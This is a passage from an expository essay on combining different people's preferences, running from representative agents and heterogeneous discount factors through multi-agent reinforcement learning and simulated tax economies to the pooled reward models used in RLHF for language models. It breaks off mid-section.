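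Kirman's remaining objection is that a representative who matches the population today may not match it after a change in policy, because the policy may affect some people more than others. He cites a study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of a rule that limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rule restricts only some investors. A representative exists both before and after the rule takes effect, but the two representatives have different preferences, so the first is a poor guide for predicting its effects.

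In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships between economy-wide measures, such as inflation and unemployment, may break down when governments try to exploit them. Many macroeconomists responded by building models from preferences and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. Economists adopted representative agents partly for this reason. But if a representative agent's preferences depend on the distribution of wealth and jobs, a change in policy can alter them too.

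Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, tested how much this matters. They simulated an economy much like the one An and colleagues had used, with identical preferences, limited borrowing and fixed working hours, and added taxes and government payments. They then fitted a representative-agent model to its totals. The model fitted well, and by a standard statistical comparison it did much better than a more flexible model with no assumptions about preferences. But the fit depended on random changes in the representative agent's tastes, even though nobody's tastes had changed in the simulated economy. These random changes accounted for more than half of the fluctuations in hours worked.

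When Chang and colleagues changed the tax system, the representative agent's estimated preferences also changed, including how strongly hours worked responded to pay. If they used the old estimates to predict the effects of the new taxes, the predictions were wrong by much more than the model's own margin of error. This problem could not be seen from the model's good fit to past totals, which is one reason some macroeconomists now model many kinds of household explicitly.

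The damage isn't always so serious. Chang and colleagues describe an experiment by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi, who simulated an economy in which firms changed prices at different times, then fitted a simpler model to the results. Some of that model's parameters also shifted when monetary policy changed, but the policies derived from it still worked well in the original simulated economy.

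## Combining people who discount the future differently

The complete-markets argument for a representative agent assumed that everybody has the same discount factor. The Global Preference Survey found large differences in patience, even within countries, so most groups don't meet this condition. A group that has to choose one plan for everybody must therefore combine its members' different discount factors. The obvious method, a weighted sum of utilities like Harsanyi's, gives odd results.

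### A couple who change their plans

Suppose Ada has a discount factor of 0.9 and Ben has 0.5. Both receive every reward in full, so a reward of 10 gives each of them 10, and they choose the option with the highest average discounted value.

| Periods of delay | Ben's weight | Ada's weight | Average | Average divided by the previous average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
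| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

The last column is the couple's discount factor for one more period of delay. It rises towards 0.9 because Ben's weights shrink so fast that the average soon depends almost entirely on Ada's. Ada and Ben each have a constant discount factor, but as a couple they are more patient about later delays than about immediate ones.

If somebody offers them 8 now or 11 one period later, the 11 is worth 11 × 0.70 = 7.7 and they take the 8. If the same choice is still a period away, the 8 is worth 5.6 and the 11 is worth 5.83, so they plan to wait. But once that period has passed, they face the original choice, and if they still average the same way, they take the 8.

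Ben always wants the 8 and Ada always wants the 11. When the choice is immediate, Ben gains 2.5 from taking the 8 and Ada loses 1.9, so their average value is higher for the 8. Seen from a period earlier, Ben's gain is half as large, at 1.25, but Ada's loss is still 1.71, so the average is higher for the 11.

Economists call this pattern present bias, which they usually look for in individuals, such as people who always plan to start exercising next week. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in an early version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that a weighted sum is present-biased whenever the people given positive weight have the same utility function but different discount factors. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods away is 1/(1 + t), a well-known formula for present bias called hyperbolic discounting. An economist who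 fits a single set of preferences to such a population could therefore find present bias even though none of its members is present-biased.

### Why a compromise discount factor fails

Ada and Ben could avoid the reversal by agreeing on a constant discount factor of 0.7. But suppose somebody offers them a deal that adds 47 to their shared reward now, takes away 140 next period and adds 100 the period after.

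- For Ben, the deal is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2.
- For Ada, it is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = 2.
- With a discount factor of 0.7, it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

If Ada and Ben compromise on a medium level of patience, they refuse a deal they both want. Ben wants it for the immediate gain and Ada for the final gain, but a person of medium patience cares too much about the loss in between to accept it.

In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv use deals of this kind to prove their main theorem. If people's discount factors differ, every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining their utility functions is time-inconsistent. Efficient means that the group respects unanimous preferences, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Non-dictatorial means that the group's preferences don't just match those of one member, or of several members with the same preferences. To be time-consistent in their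 sense, the group must keep its ranking of two plans when both are delayed equally, and must ignore any dates on which the plans are identical.

The theorem covers more than weighted sums, but it requires a smooth group utility function and more than two dates. With only two dates, the average discount factor would work, because nobody could offer Ada and Ben a deal that gives them something at the first and last dates and takes something away in between.

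"Dictatorial" is a little misleading here, because it can describe what most people would call a compromise. Pakhnin (2021) points out in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that a group that always adopted its median member's preferences would have a dictator in this sense, even though the median member would be a different person in another group.

A group also can't reliably find its median member by voting on plans. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three people whose discount factors are 0, ½ and 1. The plans and their values, using numbers chosen for convenience, are as follows.

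| Plan | Value with discount factor 0 | Value with ½ | Value with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Majority voting leads to another Condorcet paradox, in which the second plan beats the first, the third beats the second and the first beats the third. Pakhnin describes a way to avoid this cycle in a model where people share a resource. Each person proposes their ideal plan, and the group votes only on those proposals. The plan of the person with the median discount factor then wins, but only because the procedure excludes most possible plans.

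### Planners in the laboratory

The 2011 version of the paper also reports an experiment, which Jackson and Yariv later published separately as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, acted as "social planners". Each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to three roles. After each choice, the computer assigned one of the roles to another participant, who received the payment for that role.

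Jackson and Yariv represented time with coloured tokens, so nobody had to wait for money. A blue token was worth one cent to everybody, a red one δ cents and a grey one δ² cents, where δ was the discount factor assigned to the role. The planners usually saw only the resulting payments, but people made much the same choices in extra sessions that showed the tokens. This design let the researchers set the discount factors and be sure that the underlying preferences were consistent.

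In one pair of choices, two roles had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third always received 80 cents. An immediate 105 tokens paid the first two roles 105 cents each, while 160 tokens a period later paid them 32 and 144 cents, so the immediate option had the higher total. When both options were delayed by another period, the 105 tokens paid 21 and 95 cents and the 160 tokens paid 6 and 130, so the 160 tokens had the higher total. More than a third of the planners switched with the totals, choosing the 105 tokens in the first case and the 160 tokens in the second.

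Over three such pairs of choices, 75 per cent of the planners were present-biased and only one of the 60 was time-consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total payment, and the others also seemed to dislike inequality. The experiment is good evidence of how people weigh gains and losses to others, but weaker evidence of whether groups abandon their plans, since none of the planners made a plan and then had a chance to abandon it.

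### Weights that change over time

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency runs together several requirements:

- Under time consistency, if a plan is best today, the rest of it will still be best tomorrow.
- Under time invariance, the group ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
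- Under stationarity, delaying two plans equally doesn't change which of them the group prefers today.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Ada and Ben violate stationarity on the first day, when they would take an immediate 8 but plan to wait for a later 11. They break that plan only because they also start again with equal weights a period later, as time invariance requires.

They could instead multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every period, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. If person i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor βᵢ, the weight after τ periods is

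wᵢβᵢ^τ / (w₁β₁^τ + w₂β₂^τ)

Starting from one half each, Ben's weight after one period is 0.36 and Ada's is 0.64. The average discount factor for one more period of delay is then 0.757, which makes the 11 worth 8.33, so they wait as planned. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum that always counts people with different discount factors is time-consistent only if its weights change in this way.

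The drawback is that Ben gradually loses influence. His weight falls to 0.24 after two periods and to 0.05 after five. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) shows that the same rule arises when people with different discount factors pool their savings and share them efficiently. Each person there has their own consumption, which eventually shrinks towards zero or a bare minimum for everyone except the most patient.

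Millner and Heal think this is often fair. Suppose identical twins, one impatient and one patient, inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent far more. A planner with time-invariant preferences would ignore the past and take some of the patient twin's savings to make their shares equal again, which most of us would find unfair. The changing weights prevent this because they are equivalent to giving each twin a fixed weight and counting their whole lives from the inheritance onward, including the pleasure the impatient twin has already had.

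The example is less persuasive for Ada and Ben. They share every benefit, so Ben hasn't had more than Ada, and it isn't obvious why he should have less influence over their future. Millner and Heal themselves think time invariance plausibly describes decisions made by successive generations. If a country discovers oil, each generation will probably weigh the opinions of the people alive at the time, whatever its ancestors planned.

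The distinction also affects how we read the evidence. Millner and Heal object that the laboratory planners' choices tested stationarity, not time consistency. To test time consistency, experimenters would have a planner choose a plan, pay out its first instalment and then have the planner choose again. In a 2014 study of household spending, Adams and colleagues rejected a single constant discount factor for each household but found considerable support for a model with changing weights. They took this as a sign of time inconsistency, but such a household is time-consistent by Millner and Heal's definition.

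Economists still confuse the two ideas. For example, *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) studies a firm whose shareholders differ in patience. It cites Millner and Heal as having shown that non-dictatorial groups are generally time-inconsistent, but Millner and Heal were disputing that claim.

Another solution is to require less agreement between the planner and the people alive today. Pakhnin describes Feng and Ke's proposal that a planner for many generations should have to respect only preferences that everyone in every generation shares. People living one period from now would see the deal of 47, −140 and 100 as a loss of 140 followed by a gain of 100, and would reject it. A planner with a discount factor of 0.7 could therefore reject it too, even though Ada and Ben both want it. If everybody has the same utility function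 for each period's consumption, this weaker condition allows the planner to use any constant discount factor higher than that of the least patient person, without ignoring anybody.

### The same problem for a learning agent

An engineer who builds one agent to serve several people, or to pursue several objectives, also has to combine discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts from four axioms:

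1. Each objective, and the agent's combined preference, satisfies expected utility theory.
2. What the agent prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow.
3. If two policies are equally good for every objective, they are equally good for the agent.
4. The method works for any set of objectives, and every objective makes some difference.

Pitis proves that no method satisfies all four if the agent's preferences about the future don't depend on the past. This is the usual assumption in reinforcement learning, where rewards are normally Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action.

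The key step is to calculate the same quantity in two ways. Suppose there are two objectives, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and let γ be the agent's own discount factor. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's value function is a weighted sum of the objectives' value functions, with weights w₁ and w₂. The agent takes some action now and then follows one of two policies. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the two policies' values from the next step onwards, under the first and second objectives respectively. The reward for the first action is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when we subtract one policy's value from the other's.

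If we discount each difference back to the present and then add them up, the agent's preference for one policy over the other has strength

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

If we add them up first and then discount, it has strength

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results have to be equal for every pair of policies. If two policies are equally good for the first objective but not for the second, then D₁ = 0 and w₂γ₂D₂ = γw₂D₂, so γ₂ = γ. Similarly, a pair that differs only for the first objective shows that γ₁ = γ. All the discount factors therefore have to be the same, which contradicts the assumption that the objectives can be anything.

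The calculation uses the same w₁ and w₂ now and at the next step, so fixed weights cause the problem here, as they did for Ada and Ben.

### Work and play

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses at each step between work and play. Play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
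|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

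Foresight alone wouldn't help, because today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. If the agent's later choices are fixed, playing today adds 0.5 and working adds only 0.3. The agent needs some way to make today's play count against playing tomorrow.

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past, using the same rule as Millner and Heal. Both objectives start with a weight of 1. After one step, the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so another round of play is worth 0.25 and work is worth 0.27. The agent therefore chooses work, and the advantage of working grows with every step. The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because the same action earns different amounts at different steps. Adding the current weights to the agent's description of its state makes the reward Markovian again, so standard methods can find the best policy.

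### What the memory costs

The agent has to store only one extra number for each objective, far less than its whole history, and sometimes it needs even less. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hotel owners with discount factors of ⅔ and ⅓, who each earn $3 million a year. If they expand, each gives up one year's earnings and pays $1 million, then earns $6 million in every later year. The patient owner wants to expand at once and the impatient one never does. Their total discounted earnings are $13 million if they expand at once, $13.5 million if they never do, and $14.1 million if they wait exactly two years.

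An agent that can't tell how many years have passed can't follow the best plan. If it expands with a fixed probability each year, its total is at most about 13.7. The owners receive identical rewards at every step, so a common reward is not enough to make a memoryless policy optimal when the owners differ in patience.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that a step counter is always enough to maximise the total when each person has a constant discount factor. They also give an algorithm that finds the best plan efficiently unless the discount factors are extremely close together. Finding the best memoryless policy, which does without the counter, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even with a counter, the impatient people lose influence. After enough steps, the best plan always serves the most patient person's wishes, and the others' wishes only break ties.

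Pitis's remedy is also incomplete, because it determines the ratio of the weights but not the agent's own discount factor. An engineer could use the highest individual discount factor, or make the weights add up to 1 at every step, but Pitis warns against adopting a solution just because it seems to work. He regards the choice of discount factor as a question about what the agent ought to value, and leaves it open.

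The most serious drawback is that the initial weights and discount factors determine every later weight, so an agent that serves several generations would keep following the first generation's preferences after everyone in it had died. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent gives a share of η to the weights it has inherited and a share of 1 − η to fresh weights that reflect current preferences. If η is 1, the agent sticks to its original plan, and if η is 0, it ignores the past.

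He tests this on a version of the work-and-play example in which, over the first ten steps, the agent comes to value an occasional day of play instead of constant play. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its preferences at the first step. With η = 0, it plays for five steps and then once every ten, which is worth only 2.635 by those same preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten. That plan is worth 3.105, so letting the later preferences take effect reduces the value at the first step by about 3 per cent.

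## One reward or one value network for many learning agents

Pitis's agent had to serve several objectives. An engineer with several agents can give each its own reward function, which avoids combining objectives, or give them all a common reward. The engineer also has to decide, independently of the reward, whether the agents learn with one neural network or several.

### Common-reward and general-sum games

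AI researchers call any situation with several decision-makers a game, including one with robots in a warehouse. In a common-reward game, all the agents receive the same reward as each other, whatever the state and whatever actions they take. In a general-sum game, the agents' rewards can be related in any way, so common-reward games are a special case, as are zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player gains whatever the other loses.

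A team in a common-reward game can still aim to maximise its value function, since any set of policies gives all its members the same expected return. In a general-sum game, each agent i has its own value function:

Vᵢ(s; π₁, π₂, …) = agent i's expected return from state s when the agents follow the policies π₁, π₂, …

Ada's value function changes when Ben's policy does, and the policies best for her are usually not best for him. Researchers therefore look for an equilibrium instead of a maximum. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent could raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

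Murphy describes several drawbacks of this idea. A game may have many equilibria with different returns, and everyone may do worse in an equilibrium than they could under other policies. No known algorithm finds an equilibrium quickly in every game. Learning agents may not reach one either, because each is learning about others who keep changing. Even with two agents and two actions each, the policies may never converge if both agents keep adjusting them in whichever direction raises their own reward.

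### A prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of reward

Suppose Ada and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Ada's payoff first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Ada defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If each agent's reward is its own payoff, Ada gains 0.5 by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 1.5 instead of 1 if he cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if he defects. The same is true for Ben, so they both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Having the same own-payoff utility does not help them cooperate.

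If each agent instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, this common reward is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other agent's by 1.5, so it raises the sum by 1 and both agents cooperate. An engineer can make this change by editing a line of code. A government can't change what two citizens care about, but it could get them both to cooperate by fining defectors more than 0.5.

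Selfish agents may cooperate if they play repeatedly. According to *Deep mechanism design*, a review of how AI could help design social and economic policies, dilemmas that continue for an unknown time often have several equilibria, including some in which everyone cooperates. Suppose Ada and Ben each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. With discount factor γ, cooperating is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) to each, while defecting is worth 1.5 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if γ is at least one third. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. With γ = 0.9, Ada's value is 10 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the second, although her reward function is the same in both.

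### Adding up rewards is a way of weighing agents

As with the cake, whoever adds up the payoffs must decide how much each agent's units count. If Ada's payoff counts four times as much as Ben's, the common reward is 5 when both cooperate, but 4 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 5.5 when Ada defects and Ben cooperates. Ben will then cooperate and let Ada exploit him, because he also receives the common reward. This happens whenever Ada's weight is more than three times Ben's. An engineer can choose such weights by accident. If one robot's reward counts parcels and another's counts kilograms, adding the two rewards sets how many kilograms a parcel is worth.

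A shared objective can also be the product of the agents' returns instead of their sum. Murphy contrasts the two and treats the product as a measure of fairness. If two agents can get returns of either 10 and 1 or 5 and 5, the first pair has the higher sum (11 against 10) and the second has the higher product (25 against 10).

Summing the agents' rewards is so common that researchers do it even when writing about differences between agents. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) allows every agent its own reward function, then defines the goal of learning as maximising the total of all the agents' rewards. That goal is reasonable if one person owns all the robots. If the agents represent different people, the total is Harsanyi's weighted sum with every weight equal to 1.

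### How a team learns one value function

The simplest way to train a team with a common reward is to treat it as a single agent that chooses everyone's action. This soon becomes impractical, since ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. It also requires every robot to know what the others can see. Researchers often use centralised training with decentralised execution instead. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information from all the agents, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

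In one version, each agent has an actor, which is the network that chooses its actions. A critic estimates how good those actions are, and the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that the critic rates highly. A centralised critic can use every agent's observations and actions, and sometimes the true state of the simulator. Only training requires the critic, so engineers can discard it afterwards. "Centralised" refers to the information the critic uses and doesn't imply that the agents have the same goal. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) describes one well-known method, MADDPG, which gives each agent its own centralised critic so that the method can handle partly competitive tasks.

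Lyu and colleagues prove that, once the critics have learned the correct values, a centralised critic, which sees every agent's history, changes an agent's policy in the same way on average as a critic that sees only that agent's history. The centralised critic also adds random variation to these changes, although many researchers had assumed that centralised critics make training more stable and help agents to cooperate. Suppose Ada and Ben each receive the sum of their payoffs, and Ben cooperates half the time. When Ada cooperates, a centralised critic rates her action at 2 or 1, depending on what Ben did, while a critic that sees only Ada's history rates it at 1.5 every time.

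Centralised values may still be easier to learn in practice, and the choice of critic made no significant difference on most of the standard tasks Lyu and colleagues tried. But they warn against using critics that see only the true state when agents have to gather information. If a robot should check a crate's handle before lifting it, such a critic gives the situation the same value whether or not the robot has checked, so the robot may not learn to check.

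Another approach is value decomposition, which splits the team's value function into one part for each agent. The value decomposition network (VDN) assumes that the parts add up:

Q(a₁, a₂, …) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + …

Here Q is the team's expected return if the agents take the actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and each Qᵢ also depends on what agent i has observed. In the prisoner's dilemma with a common reward, we can give each agent a value of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, which reproduces the team's values of 2, 1 and 0 exactly. Each agent can then choose its highest-valued action without consulting the others, and the team gets the best result. These values measure what each agent contributes to the team, not how well the agent itself does. For example, Ada's value of 1 for cooperating combines a loss of 0.5 for her with a gain of 1.5 for Ben.

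QMIX is more flexible. It combines the agents' values with a neural network, and the only restriction is that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Even so, it cannot represent some common rewards. In the earlier example, Ada and Ben dropped their cake if they both reached for the same half, so their common reward was 1.41 for different halves and 0 for the same half. Suppose Ada's value for left is at least as high as her value for right. Then, when Ben reaches left, the team's value must be at least as high if Ada reaches left as if she reaches right, but the reward is 0 if she reaches left and 1.41 if she reaches right. If her value for right is higher, the same contradiction arises when Ben reaches right. No values for Ada and Ben can represent this game, because the best action for each depends on what the other is doing at that moment.

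### Sharing a network is a separate choice

The cake game also shows why agents with a common reward may do worse if they share a network. If Ada and Ben use one network and give it the same input, any definite choice sends them both to the same half, so the best option is to choose at random, which works half the time. If they add an input that identifies who is choosing, the network can send Ada left and Ben right. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two selfish agents can share a network without this problem, because both should defect.

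Engineers share parameters mainly to save data and memory. Every agent's experience trains the same weights, so ten robots give the network ten times as much data as one would. The network also doesn't have to grow with the team.

Whether sharing a network helps depends largely on how similar the agents' jobs are. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, compared full sharing with separate networks on tasks with a common reward. Full sharing did better in a foraging game and in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where agents can mostly behave alike, for example by all firing at the nearest enemy. Separate networks did better when several agents each controlled part of one simulated robot, such as its front or hind legs. The legs have to move differently even though the agents controlling them receive the same reward. The two results are not fully comparable, because Kim and colleagues used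 one learning algorithm for the games and another for the robots. Their own method, in which agents share most of a network but each adjusts the strength of some of its components, did well on both kinds of task.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that sharing helped in a traffic task whose agents had similar observations and objectives, but was less effective in three tasks with specialised roles. The effect of sharing also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), the established algorithm HAPPO became unstable when agents shared parameters, and some of its runs in one StarCraft scenario never converged. With shared parameters, a bad update based on one agent's experience affects every agent. The paper's own algorithm,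 which limits the size of each update, stayed stable.

So it isn't enough to ask whether agents are "the same". Hu and colleagues distinguish five ways in which two agents can differ:

- They may observe different things.
- The environment may affect them differently.
- They may affect the environment differently.
- They may have different objectives, meaning different reward functions.
- They may have different policies.

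The robot's legs differ in most of these ways but have the same objective. Under the fourth heading, two agents differ if their rewards are unequal for at least one state and combination of actions. So the selfish Ada and Ben have different objectives, because when only Ada defects, she gets 1.5 and Ben gets −0.5. An economist would say that they have the same utility function. Calling agents "homogeneous" may therefore imply a much stronger assumption in one field than in the other.

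### Nine hundred agents with one network

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) studied agents that shared a network but not a reward. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose opposite edges were joined. At every step, each agent chose to cooperate or defect, played a prisoner's dilemma with each of its four neighbours, and received its own average payoff as a reward. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, −D for cooperating with a defector and 1 + D for defecting against a cooperator. Ada and Ben's game is the case D = 0.5, which is slightly harsher than the cases they tested (D from 0.10 to 0.40).

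One small network estimated the values of cooperating and defecting for all 900 agents, using only each agent's last action and those of its four neighbours. The agents usually chose the action with the higher estimated value, and a setting called the temperature controlled how often they explored the other. Weng and Lee trained the network for 95,000 steps while gradually lowering the temperature, then stopped the learning and measured cooperation over another 5,000 steps. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different random numbers.

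The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards. Cooperation also fell as D rose. The network converged to stable estimates, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. The pattern also appeared on grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, discount factors and training methods.

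To test whether sharing was the cause, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each amount of exploration, they found the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a chosen level. As exploration increased, this D fell steadily with one network, but with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered. Weng and Lee conclude that limited sharing makes cooperation more robust.

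That conclusion is easy to misread because it uses a cooperation level of 55 per cent for the single network and only 15 per cent for the ten networks, which cooperated far less overall. Even 55 per cent isn't high, since agents indifferent between the two actions would cooperate half the time. An engineer who wanted cooperation would have done better with one network. The experiment doesn't show why, but in the grouped version about nine in ten of an agent's neighbours had a different network, so agents whose network began to favour cooperation would mostly have met agents that hadn't changed. Each network also had only a tenth of the data.

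Another test points to a cause other than sharing. When Weng and Lee added the temperature and the stage of training to the network's inputs, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, and even rose slightly. They suggest that four cooperating neighbours may be a sign of stable cooperation early in training but a temporary accident among defectors later on, and that the original network couldn't distinguish the two cases. Agents with separate networks would face the same difficulty whenever their neighbours were also learning.

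A common reward would have removed the incentive to defect. In this game, the agents' rewards add up to the number of agents that cooperate, so each agent would add 1 to the total by cooperating. But an agent would have trouble detecting its own effect, since the total would typically vary by about 15 from one step to the next if the other 899 agents chose at random. Working out how much each agent contributed to a common reward is the credit assignment problem, and value decomposition is one attempt to solve it.

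### The AI Economist's workers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a small economy of learning agents to design an income tax. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. A separate planner agent sets the tax rates for seven income brackets each year and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to do well under the taxes while the planner learns which taxes lead to the outcome it is rewarded for.

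The workers have identical own-payoff utility. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* gives the details:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins and L is the total labour it has done. The first part is the CRRA formula, and its risk parameter η is 0.23 for every worker. Each action also adds the same amount of labour for every worker, such as 2.1 for building a house. One network chooses all the workers' actions using the same weights, but each worker has its own observations and its own memory of past ones. Each worker is rewarded only for increases in its own utility.

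The workers differ in where they start on the map and in their building skill, which determines whether they earn as few as 10 or as many as 30 coins per house. For a worker who already has 100 coins, one more house adds 3.4 units of utility at the lowest skill and 10.1 at the highest, before subtracting 2.1 for labour in both cases. The most skilled workers learn to build houses, and the least skilled learn to gather materials and sell them. This illustrates Stigler and Becker's argument well, because the difference in skill produces behaviour that an observer might mistake for a taste for building.

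Compared with a tax based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, the planner's taxes raised one measure of social welfare by 8 per cent and another by 12 per cent with four workers, and by 2 and 8.6 per cent with ten. Saez's formula assumes that workers don't affect each other's incomes, but in the simulation they trade. When the planner raised a tax rate that only the most skilled worker paid, that worker bought fewer materials, and the two least skilled workers earned less. In a simpler economy without trade, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula gives.

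The results also depend on how the planner weighs the workers. Its first objective, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, divides each worker's utility by their wealth in coins. An extra coin for a worker who has 100 therefore counts 17 times as much as one for a worker who has 1,000, compared with 1.7 times under equal weights. The second objective multiplies total coins by a measure of equality and ignores the effort of working. The planner would probably have chosen different taxes under a plain sum of utilities, even if the workers had been identical.

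The workers' incomes differ because of skill, location and what they learn to do, not because some want money more than others. Lockwood and Weinzierl showed that such differences in taste can change the best tax a great deal, so the simulation can't show whether the planner's advantage would survive them. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* provides a little evidence from people. With simulated workers, the planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than Saez's on the combination of equality and total coins. When people recruited online played the game for money, the two taxes did about equally well on that measure, though the planner's did better on the measure that favours poorer workers. Differences in taste may partly explain the change, but people may also have played less skilfully than the trained agents. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real economies.

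A more recent simulation keeps the shared network but drops the identical utility. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play 100 workers, each with a written description of their job and opinions. An entrepreneur might resent high taxes while a teacher accepts them. In one version, a worker loses a fixed amount of utility whenever the model, in that worker's role, classifies the worker as dissatisfied with the tax system. The planner then divides each worker's utility by their income and adds up the results, much as in the AI Economist. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a tax one bracket away from what a worker wants halves that worker's utility. The size of the penalty determines how much the entrepreneur's resentment counts against the teacher's wages, but nothing in the workers' behaviour determines what that size should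 be.

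## Training language models on one reward for all users

Companies that train a language model on many people's judgements have to weigh one person's preferences against another's, as the designers of simulated economies do. They often don't notice, because a statistical formula does the weighing.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it grammar and facts but doesn't reliably make its answers helpful or safe. A common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe in three steps:

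1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People compare pairs of answers that models have produced and choose the better one. Engineers fit a reward function r(x, y) to these choices, where x is the prompt and y is the answer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

The second step exists because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model:

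P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the model, people choose at random between two answers with equal rewards. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices as likely as possible. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it.

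In the third step, the model is trained to maximise its average reward minus a penalty of τ × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its probabilities have moved from their starting values. Without the penalty, the model might learn to give answers that the reward function mistakenly scores highly. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

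The assumption of a shared reward enters in the second step. The function r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is judging. If Ada always prefers short answers and Ben always prefers long ones, the formula treats them as one person who can't decide. The person described by this pooled reward model resembles the economists' representative consumer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward function, but it makes the same assumption.

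### Why many Bradley–Terry models don't make one

If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, the share of people who choose one answer over another is an average of many logistic functions. Usually, no single set of rewards fits these shares.

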